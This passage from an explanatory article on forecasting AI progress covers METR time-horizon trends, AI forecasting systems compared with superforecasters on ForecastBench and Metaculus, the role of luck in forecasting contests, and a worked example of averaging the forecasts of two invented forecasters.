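| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the fall from 196 days to 89 comes from starting the trend later, and the rest comes from the new tasks. The new tasks lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR reused its old measurements for 2019 to 2022, so the first row doesn't show how the new tasks would have changed the full trend.

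The starting point would have mattered a great deal to a forecaster in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a time horizon of about one hour. Doubling every 196 days gives 3.6 hours a year later, which is below METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's first report mentioned that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024. That range gives 5 to 16 hours, which includes METR's estimate of 12 hours. But the faster rate was based on only six models, and most analysts would have trusted the longer record.

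Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested trend curves for four measures of AI capability on data not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures, driven by reasoning models. This kind of test can confirm an acceleration only after it has gone on for some time.

The latest trend may not last either. The LessWrong post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. From 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 196 days would give 44 hours a year later. Doubling every four months, close to AISI's calculation from METR's results, would give 96 hours, and doubling every 89 days would give about 206.

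Even an accurate trend describes only the tasks it was measured on. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates based on METR's horizon with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI agents doing research inside the companies. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and the original *AI 2027* figures were more than 100 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

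Some of this gap comes from differences in definition. METR times people who are new to the project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast, which would reduce the gap to three to four times. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own adjustment for vague or impossible tasks, and researchers may give harder work to better models, which would hide some progress. A trend in the time horizon is therefore reasonable evidence about the next result on METR's tasks, but much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do a laboratory's research.

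### AI forecasting systems

The newest alternative is to ask an AI system. Specialised systems combine language models with software that breaks a question into parts, searches for news and merges several forecasts into one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that read 212 sources and answered in five minutes for $8, whereas hiring human superforecasters takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

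ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from regular data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. It was slightly behind overall, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

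That result also tests earlier forecasts about AI forecasting.

| Forecast | Date given |
|---|---|
| The institute's trend extrapolation, October 2025 | November 2026 |
| Median LEAP superforecaster | 2028 |
| Median LEAP expert | 2030 |
| Median member of the public | 2033 |

The extrapolation was about four months too late, but the actual date was well within its 95% interval of December 2025 to January 2028. The human forecasts look even later, but the comparison is a little unfair because LEAP's question was when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, and the July result is closer to a tie. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on this question, whereas Todd found the opposite.

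Extrapolation has also overestimated the speed of progress. In February Metaculus (2026) reported a projection that AI models would overtake its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. By May, according to Astral Codex Ten, ordinary models were only approaching the community's accuracy. Specialised systems were ahead of the ordinary models, and the Hindustan Times reported that one of them won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems, on 5 September. In July Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of that at 15%.

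Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial reason to doubt these results, but some of its objections are sound. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human scores come from one round in 2024 and that AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. So many systems take part that one may pass the human score by luck. The benchmark also doesn't test teamwork, revising a forecast as news arrives, or working out which questions to ask.

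In early 2026 Good Judgment could also argue that superforecasters' error on market questions was about a third lower than the best AI system's. The July results made that argument out of date, but not Good Judgment's other arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 scores age, and it planned to collect new scores in autumn 2026.

None of this shows whether AI systems are good at forecasting AI. Metaculus includes questions about AI in its comparison, but its headline scores combine all subjects. People who were accurate overall in the XPT still underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the limited evidence on AI forecasters suggests they have a similar bias. Astral Codex Ten wrote in November 2026 that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer they gave only a 5% chance that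 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, a few months before OpenAI claimed to have done so.

The same article gives two possible explanations for the misses from 2022 to 2026. First, the misses may be so correlated that they amount to a single miss, which forecasters should not expect to repeat. Second, forecasters usually do well by starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, but in AI this may work less well than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more computation. AI systems rely heavily on historical frequencies when they forecast and read much the same news as people, so they would share the problem.

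Telling the system to expect fast progress doesn't fix its bias. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a system told to adopt this view raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what the view implies. That is close to adding a constant to every forecast.

AI systems have an advantage over a human panel because developers can give a system only the information available on a past date, change its instructions and see whether its forecasts improve. They could test this way whether a correction would have reduced the forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU. The test works only if the model didn't learn the answers in training, but any recent model was probably trained on text about Minerva.

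### Why last year's winner may disappoint

Luck plays a large part in forecasting contests. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions a season, and partway through the summer 2026 contest, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. A system from the company Preseen had fallen from third to 40th. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than the results of strict contests.

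With fewer questions, it is easy to pick the wrong person. If one forecaster comes closer than a rival on 60% of questions in the long run, the rival will still come closer on most of five independent questions about 32% of the time, and on most of 25 about 15% of the time. Todd's five forecasts, several of them related, are too few to rank people with similar skill.

A forecaster may also do best because of the period in which they were tested. Suppose two invented forecasters, Dora and Emil, predict benchmark scores. Dora's forecasts are usually 8 points too low and Emil's are usually 4 points too high. In a year when progress runs 10 points ahead of what anyone could have expected, Dora is 18 points too low and Emil only 6, so Emil looks far more skilled. If progress then runs 10 points behind expectations, Emil is 14 points too high and Dora only 2. An analyst who switched to Emil after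 the fast year would be 14 points off in the slow one, while the average of the two forecasts would be 8 points off.

### Averaging instead of choosing

Averaging helps when the biases run in opposite directions or the random errors differ. If the two forecasters have biases b₁ and b₂, and their errors vary around those biases with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the expected squared error of their average is

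((b₁ + b₂)/2)² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

The first term shrinks when one forecaster tends to forecast too low and the other too high, and the second shrinks when their errors are less correlated. The table gives typical errors, in points, for σ = 10.

| Situation | Dora | Emil | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora 8 too low, Emil 4 too high, independent errors | 12.8 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| The same biases, correlation of 0.7 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
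| Dora 8 too low, Emil 2 too low, correlation of 0.7 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| As in the second row, but both miss a 30-point breakthrough | 39.3 | 27.9 | 33.3 |

In the first two rows, the average beats even the better forecaster, so the analyst doesn't need to know which one is better. In the third row, both forecasters tend to forecast too low and make similar mistakes. Choosing Emil there is slightly better than averaging, but the analyst would lose more by choosing Dora by mistake than they would gain by choosing Emil. In the last row, neither choosing a forecaster nor averaging prevents a large error.

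The median FrontierMath forecast in AI Digest's survey was almost exactly right, and it combined low forecasts from one group with high forecasts from another. But on LiveCodeBench Pro, LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public all forecast far too low, so averaging the three groups' forecasts could not have come close to the actual score.

A useful average therefore needs sources that work from different evidence, such as a trend, a specialist who has tested the newest models and a generalist who asks what could delay progress. Three surveys of people who read the same news add much less. Including a source known for forecasting fast progress also doesn't guarantee that errors will cancel out. LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027* both underestimated revenue, so any weighted average of their forecasts would have been too low.
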